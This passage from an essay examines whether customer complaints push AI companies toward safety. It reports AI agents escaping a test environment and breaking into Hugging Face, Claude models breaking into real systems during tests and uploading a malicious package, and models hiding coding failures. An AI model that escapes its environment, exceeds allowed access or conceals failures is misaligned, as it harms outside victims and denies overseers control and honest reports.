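Customers can make a company careful only if they notice a failure, know whose product caused it and can switch to another. Everyday errors meet these conditions. If a lamp stays off or a chatbot is tiresome, the user knows at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reported that feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was mostly negative and thought the model often misjudged what people wanted. Altman had already said at the launch that OpenAI would prioritize making its models "nice to work with". A coding failure that the model hides is harder to complain about, since the user may not find it for weeks.

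User complaints give a company little reason to prevent severe misuse, because a criminal who gets useful help from a chatbot is unlikely to complain. Suppose one in 10 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users, or 120 people, wants help with a serious attack. A safeguard that stopped 90% of them would prevent 108 attempts, but if it also wrongly refused 0.1% of everyone else, it would annoy 1.2 million people. If the company judged the safeguard only by complaints, it would weaken it. The pressure to keep it has to come from somewhere else, such as the law, the company's own safety policy or fear of a scandal.

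Outsiders have even less influence because they have no subscription to cancel. They include the programmers misled on Stack Overflow and the news sites that lost readers to changes at Google.

Two cases from 2026 involved no customer release. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access, and one uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

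Keeping these models from the public for another year would have prevented none of this, since it happened during the companies' own tests. Running more tests of the same kind during that year would have increased the danger. Companies also use new models for their own programming and research, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on such internal deployment. When employees see a fault during this internal use, customers hear of it only if somebody tells them.

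One reply is that incidents like these still damage trust. OpenAI has more than two million business customers, and those that give an AI agent access to their code and accounts have good reason to worry if similar agents have ignored their limits elsewhere. Concern for reputation may well have contributed to the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer.

Consumers, however, don't seem to have punished OpenAI. ChatGPT gained 200 million weekly users in the two months to early November, after the break-in had become public. Business customers may have reacted more strongly, but total user numbers wouldn't show it. Fear for its reputation also gives a company a reason not to disclose incidents. Hugging Face, as an outside victim, could report what happened, but when a model misbehaves entirely within its developer's own network, the developer decides whether anyone else finds out.
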